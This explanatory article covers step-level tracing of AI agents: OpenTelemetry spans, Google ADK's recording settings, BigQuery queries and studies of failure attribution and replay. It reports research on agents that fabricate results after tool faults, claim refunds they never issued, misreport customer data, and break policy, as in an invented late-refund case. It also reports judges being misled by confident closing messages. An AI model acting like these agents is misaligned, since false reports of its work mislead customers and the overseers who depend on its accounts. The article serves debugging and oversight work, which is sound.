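# Step-level tracing of AI agents: recording each reasoning and tool step to find where a run went wrong

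## What is a trace of an agent's run, and why is the final result not enough?

Step-level tracing records each operation that an AI agent performs during a task, so that a person or a program can later find where the work went wrong. An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model outputs no more actions. Companies use agents to repair code, answer customers and search records, and a single task can take dozens or hundreds of steps. Engineers developed these recording methods to follow requests through large web services. People who work with agents also need them because an agent's last message is a poor guide to what it did.

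### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

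Codex sends the model the whole history with every query, so a wrong value that enters the prompt early stays there for every later query, unless the software shortens the history to save space.

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software gives a short example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in `auth.ts`. On the first pass, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. On the second, it calls tools to read the source file and the test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth response is plain text saying that the bug is fixed.

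Anthropic counts four "turns" here. Bolin uses the same word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so by that count the run has one turn. Researchers divide runs differently too, which makes a neutral word useful. A *step* is one recorded unit of a run, such as a model call, a tool call or a message between agents, and a *trajectory* is the ordered sequence of steps in one run. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, put four things into each step: the model's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action that the software then took, and the observation that came back. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, treat the trajectory as one long text:

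τ = C₁ ⊕ G₁ ⊕ R₁ ⊕ G₂ ⊕ R₂ ⊕ … ⊕ G_K ⊕ R_K

C₁ is the opening prompt, G_k is what the model generates at step k, R_k is what the environment returns, and ⊕ concatenates them. In both schemes, a step includes the model's output and the reply to it, but tracing software usually records these as two separate operations.

### From logs to traces

The simplest record a program can keep is a *log*, a timestamped message such as "started request for the home page". A *metric* is a number that summarises many events over a period, such as an error rate. Neither is much help in following one task from start to finish. Logs usually lack context, such as where in the program a call came from, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* points out. (OpenTelemetry is the open standard that many tools use to produce and export such records.)

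A *span* supplies that context. It records one operation's name, start and end times, named attributes, and the identifier of the parent operation that started it. A *trace* is the collection of spans that share one trace identifier. The parent links arrange these spans in a tree, whose root span has no parent and covers the whole request. *Instrumentation* is the code that makes a program emit spans as it runs.

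Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, creates spans for the agent run, the model calls and the tool calls, according to Google's *Agent activity traces*. With ADK's span names, the test-fixing run would look roughly like this:

```
invoke_agent                     "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts"
├── generate_content             model call 1
│   └── execute_tool Bash        run tests: three failures
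├── generate_content             model call 2
│   ├── execute_tool Read        auth.ts
│   └── execute_tool Read        auth.test.ts
├── generate_content             model call 3
│   ├── execute_tool Edit        auth.ts
│   └── execute_tool Bash        run tests: all pass
└── generate_content             model call 4: closing message
```

The trajectory is the run's steps in order. The trace adds the branches, the times and, if the developer chooses to record them, the inputs and outputs.

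Google used trees of this kind to find which service was slowing a request. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a web search that may need thousands of machines and many services, each with its own team. An engineer who saw a slow response often could not guess which service was at fault. Dapper attached an identifier to a request, passed it from machine to machine, and recorded a span for each remote call. Earlier systems such as Magpie and X-Trace had similar designs, but Dapper had by then run in production for over two years and covered nearly every Google process. OpenTelemetry keeps the same structure of spans, parents and roots, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add a shared vocabulary for agents.

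Dapper stored the names and times of remote calls but, for privacy reasons, not their contents. Names and times help a lot in finding a slow server, but they are less useful for finding an agent's mistake, which is usually in the text that went into or came out of a model call.

### Failures that raise no error

When an ordinary program attempts something impossible, it often stops with an exception, and the error report shows the line where it failed. Ordinary programs can also return wrong answers without raising an error, but agents routinely fail this way. Huo and colleagues give the example of a long run, with somewhere between 50 and 200 steps, in which the agent makes a bad choice at step 7. Nobody may notice any effect until step 50, and by then the agent has based many other decisions on that choice.

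This is partly by design. Strands Agents' *Agent Loop* explains that when a tool fails, the framework gives the model the error as another result instead of ending the loop. The model can then try something else or ignore the error.

Other bad results come with no error. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) sent four queries to one commercial data service, filtering by job seniority and company size. With the vendor's own spellings, `vp` and `51,200`, the service returned 28,417 results. With `vice_president` instead of `vp`, it returned none. With a hyphen in the size range, `51-200`, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. All four responses had HTTP status 200, which means success, and no error field. An agent that used the hyphen would have had no sign that its results weren't filtered by size.

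In a trace, the span for that call looks normal. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* page defines the default span status, "Unset", to mean that the operation completed without an error. The status doesn't indicate whether the returned value was true or whether the model read it correctly.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents notice faults in their tool calls. The experiment planted single faults in runs of 24 multi-step tasks from an existing tool-use benchmark. Three kinds of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the returned value, for example by shifting a number by 20 to 60 percent or dropping an item from a list. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silently altered value. The lower figure probably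 still overstates how often they detected the alteration, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Instructing agents to check every result made no difference to detection. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may be different for newer models.

What happens after a missed fault matters more to the user. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with planted faults ended in confident fabrication, meaning that the agent asserted a specific result it had never obtained. The agent accepted the faulty data when it first received it, before any retry or drift from the goal. Someone searching the trace for error marks would miss that step.

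### Right answers and sound paths

Most agent benchmarks score the outcome. A program checks the final answer, or compares the state of a database with the expected state, and returns pass or fail. The agent's steps may be acceptable or unacceptable in either case, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Sound path | Unsound path |
|---|---|---|
| **Right outcome** | The agent reads the failing test, corrects the code and reruns the tests, which pass. | The agent looks up a customer's "regular" membership, then writes "Gold member" in a note to staff; the database is still as expected. |
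| **Wrong outcome** | The agent looks up a price with the correct call, but the tool returns an out-of-date figure. | The agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when it never issued one. |

An outcome score separates the two rows and merges the two columns.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes the "Gold member" case, which occurred in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. A customer falsely claimed Gold status and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the profile, which listed the customer as "regular", but still wrote "Gold member" in the summary when it transferred the customer to a human colleague. The run earned full marks because the benchmark checked only that the agent had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged.

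Across three models, Cao and colleagues classed 27% to 78% of the successes as "corrupt" because the agent had broken a policy, misreported data, or ignored a customer's stated wishes or questions during the task. These figures are higher because they count trivial slips the same as serious ones. On retail tasks, excluding corrupt successes reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on the ordinary success rate, but lost by 0.16 to 0.27 after the exclusion.

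Outcome checks can also fail a run for a legitimate step. In another airline run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a non-refundable ticket and offered a new booking instead, which the airline's policy allowed. The customer accepted, but the simulation ended before the agent could book, so the run passed. If the booking had gone through, the run would have failed, because the check counted any change to the database as an error.

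Reading every transcript by hand is slow, so Cao and colleagues used an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to grade or diagnose another system's output or trace. Their judge, GPT-5, saw the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes that it flagged and agreed with it on about 94%. They did not review the unflagged runs in the same way, so it is unclear how many violations the judge missed.

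Judges did much worse on the refund case in the table. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed something that the database does not show. Of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, 36% were false successes. The share was close to half on airline and retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the system's state independently.

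Advani then asked five judge models, all from 2024 and 2025, to tell false successes from real ones. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspect than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, and false successes are full of it. A judge that relies on the agent's own account of the run therefore has the same weakness as the outcome message it was supposed to check.

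### Why two runs of the same task differ

A language model produces text one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software should always pick the most likely token, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Tools also add variation when they respond at different speeds or return different data.

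One different token near the start can lead the agent to a different file, whose contents then shape the rest of the run. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, using three open-weight models and two versions of the surrounding agent software. Pairs of runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A model's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repetitions of the same setup, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation.

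Results on a single task vary far more between runs than averages over 500 tasks do. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional work in real business software, the same Qwen model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 in another.

This makes it risky to blame a step just because the run that contained it failed. Kraishan planted faults in agents' runs and counted an agent as recovered if it reached the same end state as the same model had reached in a clean run. But two clean runs of the same task reached the same end state only 63.3% of the time. Compared with that baseline, a missing tool was the only fault that clearly did harm, with recovery at 39.9%. Recovery after timeouts, renamed parameters and silently altered values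 stayed within the range of ordinary variation, even though each of those runs contained a fault at a known step.

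## How does Google's Agent Development Kit record each step?

The Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source framework that Google released on 9 April 2025. A developer writes an agent's instructions and chooses its model and tools, and ADK runs the loop. *Agent Development Kit* (Huizenga and Yang, 2025) announced it as the framework behind two of Google's own products, Agentspace and the Customer Engagement Suite, and listed step-by-step inspection of a run among its features.

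Google (2026) publishes a new Python version of ADK about every two weeks, and the latest, 2.15.1, came out on 25 November 2026. Version 1.17.0, in October 2025, added built-in support for exporting OpenTelemetry data, and version 2.0.0, in May 2026, added an engine for workflows that combine several agents. Google also maintains ADK for Java, Go, TypeScript and Kotlin, though not all of them have every recording feature.

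### Four types of span

ADK creates spans automatically, so developers don't have to write recording code for each agent. Google documents four types of span. Each span's name gives the operation, then the particular agent, workflow, model or tool, as in `execute_tool get_weather`.

| Span | What it covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Agent name and description, conversation ID |
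| `invoke_workflow` | One run of a workflow, in which the developer has laid out how agents and functions follow one another | Workflow name, conversation ID, whether the workflow sits inside another one |
| `generate_content` | One call to a language model | Model name, input and output tokens, reason the output ended |
| `execute_tool` | One execution of a tool | Tool name, type and description, tool call ID, type of error if the call failed |

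In the raw data, these attributes have names such as `gen_ai.request.model` and `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. A few of them can reveal a fault on their own. The reason for ending is normally `STOP`. According to SkillsMP's *adk-debug*, a copy of the debugging guide from ADK's code repository, `MAX_TOKENS` means the output hit its length limit and is incomplete, and `SAFETY` means a filter blocked it. A sudden jump in input tokens between two model calls suggests that a tool returned something very large.

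The kit stores the text of messages in a separate group of attributes whose names start with `gcp.vertex.agent`. Of the main ones Google lists, `llm_request` contains the prompt and settings for a model call, and `llm_response` contains the output. For tools, `tool_call_args` contains the arguments of a call, and `tool_response` contains the result. These attributes may be empty, depending on settings described below.

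### How the spans fit together

The spans normally nest as in the test-fixing trace, with model calls under the agent run and each tool call under the model call that requested it. Real traces also contain a `call_llm` span, which is not one of the four documented types. It contains the `generate_content` span for the same call, and according to the debugging guide, developers can find the full request and response there.

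A parent link does not record which information influenced which decision. The second model call in a run is a sibling of the first, even though its prompt includes the first call's output and the result of any tool that ran in between. Following a wrong value through a run therefore requires reading the siblings in chronological order and comparing their text.

The tree also doesn't reliably show what information each agent received. In ADK, one agent can delegate work to another, called a sub-agent. According to SkillsMP, a sub-agent on its own branch of the conversation receives only the events on that branch, without the parent agent's history. A developer who sees the sub-agent's work beneath the parent's might wrongly assume that it received the whole conversation. The developer can check this in the `llm_request` attribute, which contains exactly what ADK sent to the model.

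When a tool contacts another service, such as a payment system, ADK passes along the *trace context*, which identifies the trace and the current span. If the other service also produces OpenTelemetry spans, they join the agent's trace. Otherwise the trace contains only the tool's own span, with its duration and perhaps its result. Since version 1.26.0, ADK has also passed this context to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, according to the release notes (Google, 2026).

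### A shared vocabulary that is still changing

Names beginning with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. ADK also names its model-call spans according to the pattern in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which puts the operation before the model. Microsoft's Agent Framework emits traces that follow the conventions too, and displays them in its own debugging panel. Monocle, an open-source tool covered in Google's *Monocle observability for ADK*, produces OpenTelemetry-compatible traces from ADK applications. There are also more specific conventions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Azure, AWS Bedrock and MCP. Common names let one program count tokens or list tool calls for agents built with different companies' toolkits.

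However, OpenTelemetry still gives the conventions the status "Development", so the names can change. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Tools that adopted an early version are supposed to keep emitting the old names until a developer opts in to the new ones, according to the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*.

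Two tools can therefore both follow OpenTelemetry's conventions and still use different attribute names. Google's documentation for ADK includes `gen_ai.system`, while OpenTelemetry's page for OpenAI requires `gen_ai.provider.name`. ADK's attributes for message text are even less standard because they use Google's own prefix, `gcp.vertex.agent`. A general-purpose viewer can display them but may not identify them as a prompt and a reply.

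### Where developers read the traces

During development, the recorded steps are usually viewed in ADK's local web interface. The command `adk web` starts a server on the developer's computer, with a chat window for talking to the agent. Google warns against using this interface in production.

Google's *Why evaluate agents* describes the interface's Trace tab, which groups the rows of a trace by user message. Hovering over a row highlights the matching message in the chat, and clicking the row opens a panel with the details, including the raw event. The interface can also save a conversation as a test scenario.

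The local server also provides the traces as structured data at a web address for each session. The debugging guide is written for coding agents and includes instructions to fetch this data and inspect the `call_llm` spans, so one agent can help debug another.

Alongside the trace, ADK keeps a history of *events* for each session: the user's messages, the model's replies, the tool calls and their results. An event ID on the span links the two records. By default, according to Google's *Use the Web Interface*, the Python version saves sessions in a small database file next to the agent's code, while the TypeScript version keeps them in memory, so they disappear when the server stops.

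After deployment, developers need to collect traces from real users in one place. ADK can send them in OpenTelemetry's standard format to any compatible system, such as Jaeger, Grafana Tempo or Datadog, and the developer only has to set its address. The `--otel_to_cloud` option sends traces to Cloud Trace, Google's tracing service, which shows each run as a "waterfall" of bars along a timeline.

Cloud Trace can also chart span durations and rates across many runs, which helps developers find slow operations. To find a bad decision, they still have to open individual runs and read the text, if ADK recorded it.

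### When ADK records the text

Two settings control whether ADK records message text, and they have different defaults.

`ADK_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT_IN_SPANS` puts the text in the span attributes. It is on by default, according to SkillsMP's copy of the guide. With the setting off, ADK fills the attributes with placeholders such as `{}` or `N/A`.

`OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` puts the text of prompts and responses in OpenTelemetry events instead. Each event is linked to a span, but a developer can store it separately. On Google's hosted service for agents, developers have to turn this setting on explicitly, because the main switch for traces and logs does not include prompts or responses, according to Google Cloud's *Set up tracing*.

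Google Cloud's *Instrument ADK applications with OpenTelemetry* recommends turning off the first setting and using the second. Long prompts can exceed the size limit for a span attribute, and they may contain personal data. On the hosted service, the text goes to Cloud Storage or Cloud Logging, where an administrator can control who reads it. When an authorised person opens the trace, Google Cloud displays the text with its span.

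The first setting also changes with the way a developer deploys the agent:

| Where the agent runs | Text in spans by default? |
|---|---|
| On the developer's computer, with `adk web` | Yes |
| On Google's hosted service, after `adk deploy agent_engine --otel_to_cloud` | No. The command turns capture off unless the developer has already set it. |
| On Cloud Run or Google Kubernetes Engine, two general services for running software | Yes, unless the developer turns it off |

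These defaults can lead a team to record too much or too little. A team that deploys to Cloud Run without checking may store customers' messages in its traces by accident. With the hosted service, developers may see complete prompts while testing the agent on their own computers but find only placeholders in the deployed agent's spans. If nobody has turned on the second setting either, the traces have names, times and token counts but no text. The team may not notice until it investigates its first serious failure, and turning capture on then only helps with later runs.

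### Searching across many runs

Reading traces one at a time is impractical when an agent has thousands of conversations a day, so Google provides a plugin that writes the agent's events to BigQuery, Google's database service for large-scale analysis. The plugin has been available for Python since version 1.21.0, released in December 2025.

Google's *BigQuery Agent Analytics plugin for ADK* lists 28 types of event. A tool call, for example, produces a `TOOL_STARTING` row with the arguments, then either a `TOOL_COMPLETED` row with the result or a `TOOL_ERROR` row. Other types cover model requests and responses, handovers between agents, changes to saved data, and pauses while a person approves an action. The Python and Go versions record all 28 types, and the Java version records 21 of them. The Kotlin version records only the start and end of each invocation.

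Unlike the hosted tracing service, the plugin stores message content by default, with a limit of roughly 500 KB for text in the table. Each row also has a trace identifier. If an OpenTelemetry span is active during the run, the plugin uses that span's trace identifier, so a developer can find a suspicious row in BigQuery and open the same run in Cloud Trace.

The plugin can also build a summary table with one row per session. Its columns include the number of tool errors, the total tokens, and the longest series of identical tool calls. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search would stand out in the table without anyone reading its transcript.

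Error counts are harder to interpret because a tool can report failure in its return value without raising an exception. Google's sample weather tool, for example, returns a dictionary with the status `"error"` and a short explanation when a user asks about an unknown city. The software treats this call as successful. In version 2.13.0, from October 2026, the plugin began to detect one common form of this failure, a result with the field `isError` set to true. It also lets developers supply their own rule for other forms.

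Rules for detecting failed tool calls are easy to get slightly wrong. Google's tutorial *Analyze ADK Agent execution with the BigQuery Agent Analytics Plugin* includes a query that counts these failures. It treats a completed call as failed if the result has the status `'ERROR'` or a field called `error_details`. When the sample weather tool fails, it writes the status in lowercase and puts the explanation in `error_message`, so the query would not count its failures.

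The plugin can also lose rows. By default, it queues up to 10,000 events in memory while it writes to BigQuery. If the queue fills up or a write keeps failing, the plugin drops rows and the agent keeps running. The plugin counts the dropped rows, and developers should check that count before concluding that a missing row means a step never happened.

### An example: the late refund

In an invented example, a shop's agent, `refund_agent`, has the tools `look_up_order`, `check_refund_policy` and `issue_refund`. Its instructions tell it to give refunds only when the policy allows them. A customer writes, "I'd like a refund for order 8841." A few seconds later the agent replies that the refund is on its way, although the order arrived 45 days ago and the shop accepts returns for only 30 days.

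The trace might look like this:

```

start   duration  tokens in/out  status
invoke_agent refund_agent                     0.00 s  4.55 s                   Unset
├── call_llm                                  0.00 s  1.10 s                   Unset
│   ├── generate_content gemini-flash-latest  0.00 s  0.90 s    640 / 22       Unset
│   └── execute_tool look_up_order            0.91 s  0.18 s                   Unset
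├── call_llm                                  1.10 s  0.95 s                   Unset
│   ├── generate_content gemini-flash-latest  1.10 s  0.84 s    690 / 20       Unset
│   └── execute_tool check_refund_policy      1.95 s  0.09 s                   Unset
├── call_llm                                  2.05 s  1.40 s                   Unset
│   ├── generate_content gemini-flash-latest  2.05 s  0.96 s    740 / 26       Unset
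│   └── execute_tool issue_refund             3.02 s  0.41 s                   Unset
└── call_llm                                  3.45 s  1.10 s                   Unset
    └── generate_content gemini-flash-latest  3.45 s  1.10 s    790 / 38       Unset
```

Nothing in the tree looks wrong. Every span has the default status, "Unset", so none carries an error flag. No tool span has an `error.type`, and all four model calls ended with `STOP`. The input tokens rise by 50 from each model call to the next, as expected when each prompt adds the last tool call and its result. The agent also called the tools in the correct sequence, looking up the order and checking the policy before issuing the refund. If the parcel had arrived 12 days ago, a proper refund could have produced the same tree.

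The recorded text is more informative:

| Step | What the text shows |
|---|---|
| Model call 1 | Receives the instructions and the customer's message; requests `look_up_order` for order 8841 |
| `look_up_order` | Returns "delivered 45 days ago" |
| Model call 2 | Receives the history so far; requests `check_refund_policy` |
| `check_refund_policy` | Returns "30-day window" |
| Model call 3 | Receives the history so far, including both results; requests `issue_refund` for order 8841 |
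| `issue_refund` | Returns "refund issued" |
| Model call 4 | Receives the history so far; tells the customer that the refund is on its way |

The mistake is in the third model call, the one after the policy result. The first two calls were sensible, because the agent needed the delivery date and the policy. By the third call it had both, and 45 is more than 30, so it should have refused the refund or passed the case to a member of staff. Instead, it requested `issue_refund`. The tool then carried out the request, and the closing message described the result accurately.

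Before attributing the error to the model, a developer should check the `llm_request` for that call. The instructions might contain an exception, such as a longer window for regular customers. The policy result might also be missing from the prompt, for example because a sub-agent checked the policy but didn't pass it on. In this case, the request contains the rule, the delivery date and the 30-day limit, so the model had the information it needed.

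With text capture off, the same model call would leave much less behind:

| Attribute | Capture on | Capture off |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | `gemini-flash-latest` | `gemini-flash-latest` |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 740 | 740 |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `STOP` | `STOP` |
| `gcp.vertex.agent.llm_request` | The instructions, the customer's message, "delivered 45 days ago", "30-day window" | `{}` |
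| `gcp.vertex.agent.llm_response` | A request to run `issue_refund` for order 8841 | `{}` |

A developer with only the right-hand column could tell from the tree that the agent had checked the policy before issuing the refund. They could therefore catch an agent that skipped the check, but not one that ignored the answer.

If the shop also uses the BigQuery plugin, the developer can look for other customers who received late refunds. Searching for `TOOL_ERROR` would not help, because all three tools succeeded. This query instead finds every conversation with a refund and lists all the tool results in it:

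```sql
SELECT session_id, timestamp,
       JSON_VALUE(content, '$.tool')   AS tool,
       JSON_QUERY(content, '$.result') AS result
FROM `adk_logs.agent_events`
WHERE event_type = 'TOOL_COMPLETED'
  AND session_id IN (
    SELECT session_id
    FROM `adk_logs.agent_events`
    WHERE event_type = 'TOOL_COMPLETED'
      AND JSON_VALUE(content, '$.tool') = 'issue_refund')
ORDER BY session_id, timestamp;
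```

The developer can then compare each delivery date with the policy the agent saw. This also depends on recorded text, because without it the query has no results to list.

In the refund case, the trace identifies the model call and the input the model received. It doesn't show whether the model compared the two numbers wrongly, gave too much weight to the customer's request, or never compared them. Google Cloud's claim that traces let developers see "exactly why an agent made a specific decision" is therefore too strong, even for a trace with all its text.

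## How much must be recorded for the fault to be findable?

In the refund example, a developer could find the bad decision only because ADK had saved the text the model received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such text helps with real failures. They built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs with a nearly complete record of each. They then hid parts of the record and counted how often a language model could still name the faulty step.

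### What TraceElephant contains

The runs come from three agent systems. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, produced 85 of the failures. Magentic-One, which has a fixed team and an "orchestrator" that assigns the work, produced 91. Both answered questions from public benchmarks that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. The other 44 failures come from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs code.

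To record the runs, Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each system and its language model. It forwarded every request and kept a copy of the request and the response, so nobody had to change the agents' own code. A step in this dataset is one agent action. The record has three parts:

- **Inputs:** everything the agent received at that step, including its instructions and earlier messages.
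- **Outputs:** the agent's response and the raw log of any tool call.
- **Metadata:** information about the whole run, such as the task, each agent's prompts and tools, and the system's design documents and code.

Three people experienced in debugging such systems marked the responsible agent and the faulty step in each run. They defined the faulty step as the earliest one at which failure became inevitable. Working separately, they agreed fairly well on the agent (0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and somewhat less well on the step (0.64). They settled the doubtful cases by discussion.

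### What happens when parts of the record are missing

*Failure attribution* means identifying the step, and often the agent, responsible for a failed run. A method's *step accuracy* is the share of failed runs in which it identifies the exact step that annotators marked, and its *agent accuracy* is the share in which it identifies the agent they marked.

The best method that only read the trace let an LLM judge list the outputs of all steps, then open the full input and output of any step it chose. With the complete record and the correct answer to the task, this "agentic" method named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the correct answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%, so the expected result is worth recording with the trace. Step accuracy was 28.1% when the judge received the whole trace in one prompt, 16.7% when it saw one step at a time, and 12.9%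 when it repeatedly narrowed down the range of steps. A version that also reran the system from the suspected step reached 33.3%.

These scores are low, but well above chance. *ReCast* (2026) reports an average of 25.1 candidate steps per failed run in the two multi-agent parts of the dataset, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs, where step accuracy was 8% when the marked step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third.

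Chen and colleagues then repeated the agentic diagnosis with parts of the record hidden:

| What the judge could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Everything except metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Everything except inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Outputs only | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Their headline result, that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, is a relative gain. Step accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points, and even with full traces the judge missed the marked step in seven out of ten runs.

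Hiding the inputs reduced step accuracy more than hiding the metadata did. A list of outputs shows the order in which agents acted, but not what each agent had read by then. A judge needs the inputs to tell whether an agent misused the right information or never received it.

Chen and colleagues criticise Who&When, a 2025 dataset, for including agents' outputs without their inputs. They estimate that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of its 184 cases, or about 39 runs. The estimate depends on their own reading of the logs. If it is right, a judge that scored above 79% on Who&When would have got some answers right by luck.

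These experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge, so the absolute scores are out of date. However, tests with newer models confirm that recorded text helps them too.

### What a judge can do with names and statuses

A trace that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults has no prompts, responses, tool arguments or tool results. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) tested how well a judge can find a fault from roughly this kind of trace. They generated 312 runs of a simulated workflow that has to update one record, such as a support ticket. In 216 runs, they planted an error by making one component choose a valid reference to a different record. Some steps later, the software looked up the reference and updated the wrong record without any error message, and a check at the end failed.

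Five models from 2026 diagnosed the runs. With the full trace, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the planted step in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while the weakest model, Qwen 3.7 Max, found it in 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then kept only the trace fields that have a direct equivalent among OpenTelemetry's generic fields. All five models still recognised almost every failed run, but none found the planted step more than 0.5% of the time. In 99% of cases they blamed the update to the wrong record, which was a consequence of the error. This was a narrow reading of the standard, since developers can record the missing text by turning on the optional fields.

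Zhu and Pu also hid one kind of information at a time. When they hid the reference that each component had chosen, no model found any of the planted steps. This was partly due to the test's design. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in where the error began, so hiding the choice made the two traces in each pair identical. Hiding the tool inputs and state changes did little harm, and four models did at least as well without them. Extra detail about later steps can lead a judge to pick a consequence of the error instead of its source. Dropping tool data from a real trace because of this result would still be risky, since a real agent's decision often appears in the arguments of a tool call.

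The same five models also read 218 of the TraceElephant runs, whose failures were not planted. Step accuracy was 9.6% to 24.3% with the text included and zero for every model with it redacted. The scores with text are no better than GPT-4o's, perhaps because Zhu and Pu shortened each request to 3,000 characters by removing the middle, which could easily cut out the sentence that explains a mistake.

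A judge may also name a faulty step when the trace has too little evidence to identify one. Zhu and Pu gave models traces that fitted two origins equally well and told them to answer "insufficient evidence" in such cases. On the more detailed of these traces, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single step every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. A team that saves too little may therefore get a definite diagnosis that the trace doesn't support.

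### Which fields each purpose needs

How much to record depends on what the team will use the trace for. Each row of this table adds to the one above it.

| Purpose | What to record | What OpenTelemetry's conventions include |
|---|---|---|
| Finding delays and explicit errors | Operation name, start and end times, parent span, status, type of error, model name, token counts | Included by default |
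| Finding a bad decision by reading | Instructions and full input of each model call, its output, tool definitions, tool arguments and results, which agent acted, messages between agents | Fields for most of the text, but the developer must opt in |
| Replaying a run exactly | Versions of the code and model, all settings, every outside input, the order of parallel events, the state of files and databases | Model settings such as temperature and seed, but no copies of files or databases |

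Diagnosing a run with several agents requires recording a little more. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) adds the decisions of *guardrails*, automatic checks that allow or block an action, and the calls agents make to one another, each with its time and status. If a guardrail blocked a search, a developer who saw only the model and tool calls might conclude that the agent had never tried to search.

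### What exact replay needs

Replay means rebuilding a run up to a chosen step from recorded results, then letting it continue live. The software needs the recorded results because the model may respond differently if it receives the same prompts again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that stores the messages, settings, tool definitions and response for each model call, and the arguments, returned value and any error for each tool call. During replay, the system supplies the saved responses and tool results instead of calling the model or running the tools, and restores the agent's files from a checkpoint.

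The system described in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) looks up each saved response by a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the entire request. If even one character of the request changes, the hash no longer matches. A prompt that includes the current time would therefore fail to match unless the recorder had also saved the time. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) similarly requires the recorder to capture every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.

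It is easy to overlook a setting needed to reproduce a run exactly. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 archived failures without calling any model. The failures came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone, email and music apps. A replay counted as exact if it printed the same text, made the same changes to the databases and got the same test results. With the settings declared for the original runs, 42 of the 71 replays were exact. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised that to 68.

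Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 runs, the first difference was in the text of a login token, whose expiry time the app had picked at random. At least 24 of these runs still ended with the same data and test results. In the other four mismatches, the printed text and test results were the same but the databases differed, so a developer who compared only the logs would have missed all four.

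Even an exact match may not be enough if the agent will continue from that point. In one run, both ways of replaying passed every check. Liu and Lu then made the same request for a password reset code in each replayed copy. The copies gave the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were at different positions, which no log had recorded.

### Personal data and secrets

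The fields that help most with diagnosis are also the most sensitive. The input to a model call can contain a customer's name, address and whole conversation, and the arguments of a tool call can contain a password or an access key. OpenTelemetry warns that these fields may contain sensitive information. In its documentation for the Kotlin version of ADK, Google advises caution when capturing full messages in production.

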